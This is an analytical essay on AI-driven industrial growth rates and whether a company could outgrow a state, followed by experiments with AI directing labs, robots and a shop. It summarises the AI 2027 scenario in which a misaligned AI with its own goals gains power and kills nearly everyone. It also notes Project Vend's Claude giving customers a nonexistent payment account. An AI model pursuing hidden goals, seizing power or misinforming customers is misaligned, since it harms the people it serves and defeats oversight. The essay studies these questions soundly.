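*The AI Industrial Explosion* also estimates, metal by metal, how much more equipment mines would need as they move to poorer ore. Among the metals that industry uses in bulk, copper is the main concern. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would take about another 800 million tonnes. Mining each tonne would need about 1.4 times as much equipment as now after a doubling, and about 3.3 times as much after a tenfold expansion. By the tenfold point, miners would be close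 to the grade, around 0.1% copper, below which the metal is bound up in ordinary rock and takes perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much energy to extract. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and both aluminium and iron are plentiful. Binder concludes that poorer ore would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

A few rare metals are harder to replace. Dysprosium lets the strong magnets in motors withstand heat, and most of it comes from southern China and Myanmar. Ferrite magnets, which need no rare earths, store about a tenth as much magnetic energy. The world produces only seven or eight tonnes of iridium a year. These metals make up very little of industry's inputs by dollar value, but a company that lost its supply of dysprosium might have to redesign its robots.

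Oil would run short first. People have extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that doubling the capital stock would take 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, and that a fivefold expansion would take more than all the oil that remains. An economy that switched to electricity could keep growing, but more slowly. If plants ran round the clock and generating equipment cost what is projected for 2030, the economy would double in about 17 months on nuclear power and 18 months on solar panels with four-hour batteries, compared with 11 months on fossil fuels.

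### Better methods, including some old ones

Firms designed the factories of 2017 for expensive workers and low interest rates. Binder next asks how fast an automated economy could grow if it chose existing or past methods that suit it better. It would not need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. AI could run average plants more like the best ones. Equipment could be cheaper and less durable, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years is a tiny part of the total for most of its life.

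Cheap robot labour would also make older production methods attractive. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but ties up more capital. As a result, the maximum growth rate that Binder calculates from US tables has more than halved since 1947. With cheap robot labour, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers can be a better choice than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machinery.

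Together these changes bring his central estimate of the doubling time down to between four and eight months. He is most confident about removing what only human workers need. That change and faster construction would give a doubling time of about nine months without the others. The gain from less durable equipment is less certain, because the minimum costs of building each kind of equipment are estimates by Anthropic's Claude models, not measurements.

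### How quickly a power source repays its energy

*Energy payback time* is how long a power source takes to produce the energy used to make it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that relies on such panels cannot grow faster than 10% per day, a doubling time of about seven days, even if nothing else limits its growth.

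With 2017 technology, the limit is much tighter. Binder calculates that if solar panels powered a fully electric economy, the power industry's payback time would be about 1.6 years and the whole economy would double in about 17 months. He then designs the lightest solar power system he thinks engineers could build after decades of progress. Its panels are thin plastic films that roll out over the ground and last one year. In 10.4 days, the system would generate as much energy as it took to make the panels, iron-air batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power line.

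Factories also take energy to build, and in a fast-growing economy they have had little time to make up for it through their output. Binder's equation for the daily growth rate g is g(10.4 + 154g) = 1, where the 154g term accounts for the energy used to build the factories. The solution is 0.054 a day, which gives a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in building and processing raise this to 16 days. If the factories needed as much capital as today's do, the doubling time without delays would be about a month.

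This limit applies to a power system that nobody has built. Its panels use cells with two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing material, and manufacturers have not yet produced such cells at this scale. The design needs a catalyst in the batteries to last a year, but researchers have only shown it working for hundreds of hours. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out once the system reached about five times the world's present power use, although Binder thinks seawater could supply iodine and other designs could avoid caesium.

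Fast energy payback also adds little to growth unless other industries speed up too. In a version of Binder's model that uses existing technology, making energy free shortens the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel then limit growth. He thinks robots and chips, which have longer supply chains, could plausibly limit growth more than energy does, but he finds their maximum production speed harder to calculate from physics.

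### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, writing for Forethought, start from workers instead of industries and divide the explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps using cameras and microphones to follow each task and give advice. In the second, robot factories build more robot factories without human labour. In the third, very small machines, which Davidson and Hadshar call nanotechnology, build a wide range of structures.

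They estimate a gain of about tenfold from the first stage. Better instructions might make each worker twice as productive, better organisation might make firms three times as productive, and former office workers might double the number of people in manual jobs. These factors multiply to 12, which they round down. The figures come from pay gaps and differences between firms, not from tests of workers under AI direction. The factor of three looks high compared with the American data Binder uses, in which plants at the 90th percentile get about 50% more output from the same inputs than average plants. He thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap. Doubling the number of manual workers would also not double output without more tools and machines.

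For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time of robots in two ways. One compares the capital in factories with what the factories produce. In 2022, US manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value. (Their note says billions, which cannot be right for a sector this size.) Dividing the capital by the yearly value added shows that factories take about 2.1 years to produce their own value. Davidson and Hadshar think that longer running hours would roughly offset the costs they left out, and that better management by AI could cut the time by a factor of two to four. They settle on a first doubling time of a year or less.

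The other estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot takes to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night at twice the average pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. This payback time is the robot's cost divided by its yearly earnings, but the note's summary table inverts the ratio, as it does for factories.

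Five months is too short, because robots need factories, and the cost of a factory is normally spread over many years. If a factory has to repay its cost in one year instead of ten, the share added to each robot's price rises tenfold. Building factories in weeks would also be very expensive, if possible at all. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to a year or less because AI would do the office work whose cost is now part of a robot's price. They trust this method less than the first. They end the appendix by suggesting "a few years", which fits poorly with both results.

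The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting their first method, and that method uses the same kind of dollar figures for American industry as his. Past growth gives a more independent comparison. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years.

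### How much faster growth could become

Manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they produce more of them. If robots and the factories that make them cost half as much to build, the same resources would produce twice as many and the growth rate would double. Forethought expects these costs to halve after every one to five doublings of the robot stock, based on learning curves in other industries. The figure for the whole economy is about three.

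Suppose the number of robots doubles in one year at first, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the next three take nine months. However many more doublings follow, the total time never reaches six years. That limit would be ten years if the doubling time halved after every five doublings, and two years if it halved after every doubling.

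The learning curve cannot continue forever. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, about a billion times as many as people have built. Extending the learning curves that far gives doubling times of a few days in their cautious case and less than a second in their most aggressive one. The second result is absurd, which shows that learning curves are a poor guide to distant technology. Cheaper robots alone would not be enough in any case, because growth would stall if any other essential equipment stayed expensive.

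Davidson and Hadshar look to living things for a more realistic limit. Some bacteria populations double in hours, but bacteria are too simple to be a model for machines that could rebuild an economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their population in days in ideal conditions, and rats in about six weeks. They therefore take days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time for robots.

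Smaller machines could copy themselves faster because small objects take less time to build. One reader of Binder's series estimated that machines a fifth of normal size could copy themselves in about five weeks, but noted that ovens and electric motors do not speed up in the same way. Binder points out that algae do not generate electricity or send energy over long distances, so their growth is a poor guide to how fast an industrial economy could grow. Tiny machines would face the same burden of storing and moving power as large ones. He cannot rule out, on energy grounds, a doubling time of several days for tiny machines that did everything locally.

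### What the calculation assumes

All of these rates require machines to do every job in the industries that matter. Binder replies that a few exceptions would change little. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Like the growth models with lagging tasks, this argument assumes that displaced workers can do the remaining work. If that work requires rare skills, such as those needed to install a lithography machine, labour would run short much sooner.

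Input-output tables also omit dependencies that could stop a single company. They record how much each industry buys, but not whether another supplier exists or how long an engineer takes to learn the work. The capital data are even coarser, covering only about 70 industry groups, so a chip fab gets the average for its group. The model also leaves out foreign trade, and so assumes that the country can make the machines it now imports. These simplifications make little difference to an estimate of how much steel or concrete an economy needs, but they could greatly affect an estimate of how soon a particular company can obtain a machine that only ASML sells.

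Binder's figures are maximum growth rates, not forecasts, and he says actual growth would be lower because people will consume some of the output. The figures show that, once machines can do the work, neither ore nor construction time would hold the economy to a few per cent a year. They don't show whether or when machines will be able to do it. Vasco Grilo, a reader of the series, commented when sharing an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* by Moorhouse (2026), that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

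Binder accepts that firms may take time to adopt the machines, but argues that a few years' delay is trivial when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects AI workers to spread faster than cars or trains did, because adopting them would be more like hiring skilled staff. This is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion will ever happen. But for a company trying to outrun a government, the delay counts from the day it gains its lead, and a few years would roughly double the time Binder allows for the first doubling of electricity.

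## Could one company outgrow a state? The calculation and the dispute

How long a company would need to overtake a state depends on the company's doubling time, how far behind it starts and how fast everyone else grows. Tom Davidson analyzes these factors in the Forethought essay that sets the threshold for outgrowing the world at half of world GDP. The essay is mostly about countries, but an appendix extends the argument to a company. Davidson considers only whether economic growth could be enough without military action.

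### How a lead in output could widen

If two economies both grow by 3% a year, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. Davidson's argument needs *superexponential* growth, in which the growth rate itself rises as the economy expands. He expects this once AI and robots can do all the work, because an economy could then turn output into more labour and the extra labour into more output. He illustrates it with the equation

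Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k sets the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Output becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(kY₀), so the equation can describe growth only before physical limits slow it.

Suppose the leader's output is 50% larger than the laggard's. At 3% growth, the laggard needs about 14 years to reach the leader's present size. If both follow the same growth path, the laggard stays 14 years behind even as growth accelerates. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader's output is 128 times the laggard's and over 99% of their combined total.

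Davidson doubts that a leader with less than half of world output could bargain its way above half, because other countries can trade with one another. If the leader refused to trade, its share would shrink towards zero, so it couldn't credibly threaten to do so. But he thinks AI could lift the United States above half. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's also grew eightfold, it would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States a share of about 73%. This is a loose comparison, since Britain took four centuries and ended with only 8%. The United States and its allies together already produce slightly more than half of world output.

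A leader that stopped trading would have to rebuild whole industries. Davidson supposes that the break in trade would cut every country's output to a third, which leaves the leader's share unchanged. That result depends on both sides losing the same proportion. If a leader with 60% of output lost two-thirds of it, while the others kept trading among themselves and lost only half, the two sides would end up with equal output. Davidson considers a gradual separation more plausible, in which the leader's output never falls but grows more slowly for a while.

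### Whether others could copy fast enough

Davidson is least sure about technological diffusion. A leader has to discover new technology, whereas others can copy it. Firms that sell access to a model let customers train rival models on its output, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. Each sale makes the seller richer but also lets other countries learn about the technology, so a government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to ban profitable sales. Davidson thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort, which might come from a small group that had seized power or a US-led bloc that wanted to outgrow authoritarian states.

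Daniel Kokotajlo disputed this in a written exchange with Davidson, arguing that people copy at human speed. If the leader's AI makes progress at 100 times the normal pace, German engineers who take apart its latest robot still need months to learn how to build one, and by then the design is obsolete. Leaks would also dwindle, because few people would know the secrets. Davidson answered that other countries would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing.

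Kokotajlo imagined rivals with no comparable AI for months or years. Davidson conceded that in a fast software intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and that Germany might then fail to catch up. But he expects software progress to slow eventually, after which others would have almost equally good AI. If industrial growth still had years to run, they would have time to copy the leader. Their disagreement about diffusion therefore depends on whether the leader can finish most of its industrial growth before its software lead ends.

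One of Davidson's other replies counts against the idea that a company could outgrow a state. If 51% of the world can outgrow the other 49%, a majority within that 51% could later outgrow the rest of the bloc, so countries might hesitate to join. Davidson answers that a single country need not worry about this, because its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away. A government with that power could also stop a company from breaking away.

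### From $1 trillion to half the world's capital

In Davidson's company scenario, the leading firm first gains a monopoly on the most capable AI. It might be the first to automate AI research, then protect its position by buying up most AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging rivals. It would control almost all cognitive labour, because AI would do far more thinking than people. It would then need to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before another company caught up.

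Davidson puts the world's stock of physical capital at about $400 trillion, four times world GDP. Buying half of it at $1 trillion a year, more than the US government spends on physical capital, would take 200 years, so the company would have to build machines that build more machines. Davidson gives it $1 trillion of capital to start with, which he calls generous, and nine more months of monopoly. Its capital would have to double every month to pass the world's current stock in that time, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. He would bet against this immediately after AGI, when he expects a doubling time of about a year, in line with Binder's estimate.

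The same arithmetic works for other targets and growth rates. Let K_company and K_others be the two starting stocks of capital, and g_company and g_others their growth rates. The company catches up when K_company × e^(g_company × t) equals K_others × e^(g_others × t), which gives

t = ln(K_others/K_company)/(g_company − g_others)

Each growth rate is ln 2 divided by the doubling time. If the rest of the world does not grow, 400-fold growth takes 8.6 doublings. Overtaking the host state takes only 6.6, assuming it holds an illustrative $100 trillion in capital, roughly what the United States would hold if its share of world capital matched its share of world output.

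| Company's doubling time | Years to overtake the world ($400 trillion), if it stands still | The world, if it doubles every two years | One state ($100 trillion), if it stands still | One state, if it doubles every two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 8.6 | 17.3 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 6 months | 4.3 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 3 months | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 1 month | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

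The doubling time matters much more than the size of the target. A target a quarter as large requires only two fewer doublings, and starting with ten times as much capital requires 3.3 fewer. If American capital is $34 trillion, Binder's figure, instead of $100 trillion, the company would still need 5.1 doublings. To overtake the $100 trillion state within Davidson's nine months, the company's capital would have to double about every six weeks. With a two-year lead, doubling every 3.6 months would be enough.

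Growth elsewhere delays the company most when the company itself grows slowly. If the world economy doubles every two years, a company that doubles every year needs twice as long to overtake it as it would if the world were not growing. If others grow as fast as the company, it never catches up.

A constant doubling time may understate the company's growth. On Davidson and Hadshar's learning curve, with a doubling time that starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, the company would overtake the $100 trillion state in 4.7 years and the world in 5.2. But the formula leaves out obstacles. A trillion dollars of data centres cannot copy itself the way a trillion dollars of machine tools and robots might. The company's factories would also be on some state's land, and its growth would depend on what others will sell it until its industry is self-sufficient.

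### Davidson's correction

Davidson originally reasoned that if rivals reached AGI while they still had more physical capital, they would build more machines in the next doubling. They would learn more from building them, improve their technology and stay ahead. The company would therefore have to pass the halfway mark before rivals reached AGI.

He later corrected the deadline for monthly doubling from when the company first has AGI to the end of the software intelligence explosion, which gives the company longer to experiment with robots. Smarter AI might also learn more from each machine it built, so rivals with more factories would not necessarily have better technology.

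Davidson's most plausible version gives the company a six-month lead, about $250 billion of physical capital and robots that double every month at first and faster later. If the doubling time stayed at one month, $250 billion would grow to $16 trillion in six months, or 4% of the world's stock of physical capital. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, the company would pass the world's $400 trillion in about five and a half months. The company's success therefore depends on growth accelerating from a pace already far beyond anything in manufacturing. Davidson would still bet against the company on economic grounds, but less confidently than before.

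### Whether suppliers could hold out

Kokotajlo thinks a company could outgrow the world by trading with it. It would sell software, medicines and films, then spend the income on raw materials and labour to build a robot economy. Once that economy could sustain itself, the company would no longer need customers or money. It would keep its best AI for itself, so its suppliers could not use their earnings to buy that AI and compete.

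Davidson objects that existing companies own much of the knowledge and machinery that would make fast growth possible, and may demand a large share of the gains. His main examples are the chipmaker TSMC and its lithography supplier, ASML. If a leading lab's AI helped ASML design a better machine, it is unclear which of them would get the profits. ASML could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and deal with the second-place lab.

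Kokotajlo suggested that the lab could get around ASML by stealing its data, buying the company, bribing its staff or paying its suppliers to sell to the lab instead. He thought the lab could then build its own machines in under six months. He added that few other suppliers are in as strong a position as ASML. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because chip companies already guard against it and keep important knowledge in people's heads or on computers with no internet connection. ASML's factories also contain many years of its suppliers' output, so replacing them would take many months even with far better engineering.

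Neither of them had evidence about how fast a superhuman engineer could rebuild ASML. But the effect of supplier power on growth is easy to calculate. If suppliers took half of the surplus the company would otherwise reinvest, its growth rate would halve. A three-month doubling time would become six months, and the time to overtake a $100 trillion state that did not grow would double from 1.7 years to 3.3. The payments would also add to other companies' capital.

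Suppliers such as ASML can wait to make a deal only if a second lab will catch up with the leader. The leading labs have recently been a few months apart, which would favour ASML. Davidson thought Kokotajlo's best argument was that the leader might sabotage its rivals and stay alone for years, leaving ASML nobody else to deal with. Sabotage would also give the government a strong reason to intervene.

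Kokotajlo went further, arguing that even a state as small as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a six-month lead and nobody attacked or blockaded it. For a company, the equivalent condition is that its own government does not intervene. His argument is about how fast the leader could grow if left alone, so it does not rebut the claim that a government would have time to respond.

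### Nanotechnology as a short cut

The company might not need to copy ordinary factories. Kokotajlo described a scenario in which it pays for access to perhaps thousands of biology and physics laboratories. Its AI has already worked out the theory, so the laboratories run only the experiments needed to choose between the best designs for microscopic machines. The company then builds the machines, and the whole process takes less than three months. Kokotajlo put the probability of this between 5% and 50%, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5%.

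Both figures are guesses. Kokotajlo supports them mainly by arguing that earlier inventions, such as nuclear weapons and mobile phones, would also have sounded absurd to people a few generations before. That is a reason not to dismiss the idea, but it isn't evidence for a figure of three months. Binder's energy calculations allow for tiny machines that copy themselves within days, but they assume that such machines already exist, and most of Kokotajlo's timetable is the time needed to invent them. If the scenario is possible, it defeats the delay argument more thoroughly than any of the others, because the company would need neither a large stock of factories nor ASML's cooperation.

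### The robot economy in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, describes how the build-up might look. A fictional American company reaches *superintelligence*, AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task, in December 2027. The authors chose 2027 as the single most likely year, but their median estimates were later.

"AI 2027" describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments create special economic zones in 2028, where AI plans production and ordinary regulations do not apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Displaced workers build factories while AI instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses, and most of the new capacity is used to build more. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. In the scenario, the zones' economy would double in about a year if they had to supply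 themselves, but it grows faster because they can trade with the rest of the economy.

They compare this with the conversion of car factories to weapons production in the Second World War, and note that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. But weight is a poor measure of self-copying, because a car factory makes neither its own presses nor the steel they need. Binder's method includes those industries and gives a similar doubling time, so his estimate supports the scenario better than the car factory does.

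By late 2029 in the story, about two years after superintelligence, everyone knows that the robots could overpower people. A government that wanted to stop the build-up would have had time, but this one supplies the zones, waives the rules and gives the AI a growing role in its armed forces. It has also placed officials on a committee that oversees the company. The AI gains power because officials trust it, and the company never has to outproduce an unwilling state.

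In the AI 2027 branch where the race continues, the AI has goals of its own and eventually kills nearly everyone, so the company's owners do not win either. If developers succeed in making AI do what they intend, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* expects a few dozen technology magnates and members of the US executive branch to share power.

### Shulman's case for faster doubling

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argues for much shorter doubling times in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. Like Binder, he reasons that once machines can do the work, industry can grow as fast as it can copy its own equipment.

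He bases his estimate of that speed partly on how quickly equipment would pay for itself. Nvidia's H100 chip costs about $30,000 and does roughly as much computation as a human brain. If it could do work worth $100 an hour, it would pay for itself in 300 hours, or less than two weeks. Chipmakers normally recover the cost of their factories over many years, and recovering it faster would raise chip prices. In 2022, TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion and plant and equipment worth about $100 billion, so it would have to charge about 2.4 times as much to recover that $100 billion in one year. Even if the H100's full price rose in proportion, the chip would pay for itself in about a month.

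This shows that investors would want to build chip factories, but not how fast they could build them. The $100 an hour is also today's price for scarce human expertise. That price would fall sharply once cognitive labour became plentiful, so later chips would take much longer to pay for themselves.

Shulman says the best solar panels in sunny deserts generate as much energy as it took to make them in about two-thirds of a year. He expects roughly another tenfold improvement, like the one solar power has already had, to let the energy supply double in a month. Like Davidson and Hadshar, he points to living things such as duckweed, which doubles in a couple of days, though unlike an industrial economy it doesn't have to make lithography machines.

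If a state's stock of machines doubles every month, it grows 4,096-fold in a year. Shulman therefore thinks a state with a year's lead could fill the oceans, the Moon and the asteroids with its machines before anyone else arrived. Its advantage could last even after others had equally good AI, because it would already hold the resources. At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, the stock would only double during that lead, so Shulman's conclusion depends on the monthly rate, which he extrapolates from better technology and from biology.

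Robot production grows much more slowly today. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot output doubles about every three years on average and cannot rise much above that trend until new factories open. At that rate, a company would need 20 years to overtake the $100 trillion state. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a sceptic debating Ajeya Cotra expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion practical robots.

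This is closer to Binder's position than it sounds. Epoch's figures imply that manufacturers make about 17,000 humanoids a year. Growing from 17,000 robots to 100 million takes 12.5 doublings, so doing it in 10 to 20 years would mean doubling every 10 to 19 months. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the company starts with a few thousand robots or with $1 trillion of machinery that can already copy itself.

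### More output than a state, but more power?

A company might not need many times a state's output to overpower it. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026), Davidson and William MacAskill discuss why having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Thirty years is about how long countries have recently taken to double their output. But the comparison works only if the larger economy has also made 30 years' worth of technical progress. A company that doubled its output by copying existing machines would not have better technology.

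Nuclear weapons further weaken the link between output and power. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country. Shulman thinks a large enough industrial lead could change this, since a state might build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile and send small drones to find and disable the weapons on the ground. That would require far more than parity in output and take longer than reaching parity.

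A company's host state has simpler ways to coerce it than nuclear weapons, such as sending police to a factory, freezing a bank account or cutting off electricity. The company would have to survive those measures from its first doubling, long before its output approached the state's.

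## Experiments in which AI directs people and machines

Until a company has robots that can build more robots, its AI has to work through people and through machines that other firms made. Since 2025, researchers have tried small versions of this arrangement with laboratory novices, a robot dog, two shops and a café. Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold estimate for AI-directed labour does not rest on tests of this kind.

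### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. The participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to have access to both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

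The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made things worse. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest advantage was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and succeeded about six days sooner on average. Even this difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

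After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no gain and a doubling, which is how much Davidson and Hadshar guessed better instructions could raise a worker's output, though success rate and output are different measures.

Hong and colleagues sized the trial on the expectation that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. At the actual success rates, a trial of that size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result therefore counts against a very large benefit from these models, but provides little evidence about a moderate one.

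Participants' chat records suggest why the benefit was limited. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in another task they often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Those who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, the only task where Hong and colleagues could check this. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source, above any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

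A company directing workers would use AI differently. In the trial, the novices decided what to ask, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture for it to examine. An AI that followed the work through a camera could interrupt when it detected a mistake, as Davidson and Hadshar envisage. The trial's models are also old by now, and the newest two, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in its last weeks, in August 2025. On the other hand, the organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, so the participants skipped the work of obtaining equipment, which is a large part of conversion.

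Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for AI connected to tools that automate laboratory work. In the most fully automated setup, a *closed-loop laboratory*, a model proposes experiments, robots carry them out, and the model uses the results to propose the next round. The work then no longer depends on a novice's manual skill. But laboratory robots mostly move standard containers between fixed positions, so a model's success there doesn't show that it could run a robot in an unfamiliar workshop.

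### Programming a robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 test in which eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, split at random into two teams of four. Each team had one day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with steering software the team wrote, and finally with no human steering. One team could use Claude, Anthropic's model.

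The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, the Claude team took about half as long. Neither team got the robot to bring the ball back by itself, although the Claude team's robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it around.

Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and reading its sensors. There were several ways to do this, and some of the advice online was wrong. The team without Claude believed an incorrect claim, gave up on the easiest method and was still stuck at lunchtime. The organisers then gave it a hint. A company that bought or rented thousands of existing machines from different makers would have to solve the same connection problem for each type of machine.

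Although Claude sped up other work, the team without it was quicker to write a program for steering the robot and to plot the robot's position. The Claude team wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. The Claude team also told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot.

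The experiment lasted one day and involved only two teams, so one good programmer could account for much of the difference between them. Anthropic also points out that its staff use Claude every day. Losing access to it disoriented them, and the gap would probably have been smaller among people less used to AI.

The follow-up, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands, but gave no other help. In August 2025, the best Claude model had failed at the same test because it got stuck connecting to the robot. By June 2026, Opus 4.7 finished in under ten minutes what had taken the faster human team three hours.

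| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time for the four tasks that all completed | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
| Time for all five programming tasks | Did not finish | 264 min | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Robot fetched the ball by itself | No | No | No |

Ilie and colleagues ran only three trials, but the times varied little between them. In the task in the last row, Opus 4.7 could place the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but could not control where it went. That required noticing that the ball was drifting, working out how the last push had caused this and adjusting the next one. A researcher with more robotics experience programmed the whole task. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models very probably could too, with more time and better supporting software, though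 that is a company's expectation about its own product.

### From commands to movements

Claude had to choose where the robot dog should go, and the manufacturer's software moved its legs. Ilie and colleagues say that none of their tasks tested low-level control, such as writing the rules that govern a robot's motors. By 2025, Anthropic had tested something close to this in simulation by asking Claude to train a model that could control a four-legged robot. It found that Claude could not yet do this without human help.

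Many developers of general-purpose robots now use *vision-language-action models*. These models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and produce movements for the robot's arms and hands, updating them many times a minute or even many times a second. Developers usually start with a model already trained on text and pictures, which helps it connect the word "cup" with the cup in an image. They then train it on records of robots doing tasks to teach it which movements go with which images and instructions.

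Many of those records come from *teleoperation*. A person steers a robot from a distance, for example with a hand controller or a second arm that the robot copies, while a computer stores the camera footage and the robot's movements. The model learns to imitate the person. The first developers of language models could train on the enormous quantity of text already on the internet, but an hour of teleoperation takes an hour of somebody's time and a working robot. Developers supplement this data with simulated practice and videos of people, but simulators get friction and soft materials slightly wrong, and videos don't record how hard a hand is gripping. This fits the assumption in Farboodi and colleagues' growth model that AI learns a task from data generated by doing it.

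Long tasks are harder than short ones because errors accumulate. Google DeepMind's robot model reportedly sorted parts at Mercedes-Benz with 96% success. If a robot completed each step of a job with that reliability, failures were independent, and a single failure ruined the job, it would finish a ten-step job 66% of the time and a fifty-step job 13% of the time. With 99.9% reliability per step, it would finish the fifty-step job 95% of the time. Robots that notice a mistake and try again do better, so recovering from errors can help more than making slightly fewer of them.

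Teleoperation is also the basis of an argument that robot control will not hold AI back for long. If a person can operate a robot from another building with a screen and a controller, then operating robots is a remote job. An AI that can do every remote job can therefore operate a robot as soon as one is available.

The logic is fine, but it depends heavily on the word "every". A model could outdo people at writing software, negotiating contracts and designing factories, and still be clumsy with a robot's gripper. People who steer a robot draw on a sense of space and movement that they have practised since infancy, and little of it is written down. In a small example from Project Fetch, human volunteers with a hand controller and some practice gently nudged the ball home, but the program Opus 4.7 wrote for the same job failed. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the people steered from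 moment to moment and Opus 4.7 had to write its instructions in advance. Still, it suggests that AI could take over most office work some time before it can take over the teleoperator's job.

It is hard to say how long that gap would last. Opus 4.7's progress at connecting to the robot took about ten months, and Anthropic had not set out to improve its models at robotics. That is a reason to doubt that the gap would last for decades. But connecting to a robot is a programming problem, and language models have improved fastest at programming, so they may not improve as quickly at touch and balance.

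### Running a shop for months

A company trying to build industrial strength would also have to buy, hire, schedule and keep accounts for months, which neither the laboratory trial nor the robot dog experiment tested. The closest experiments are very small businesses run by AI, all involving Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first of these experiments, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler. The shop lost money. The model let customers talk it into discounts, sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that sell online for $15.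 For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

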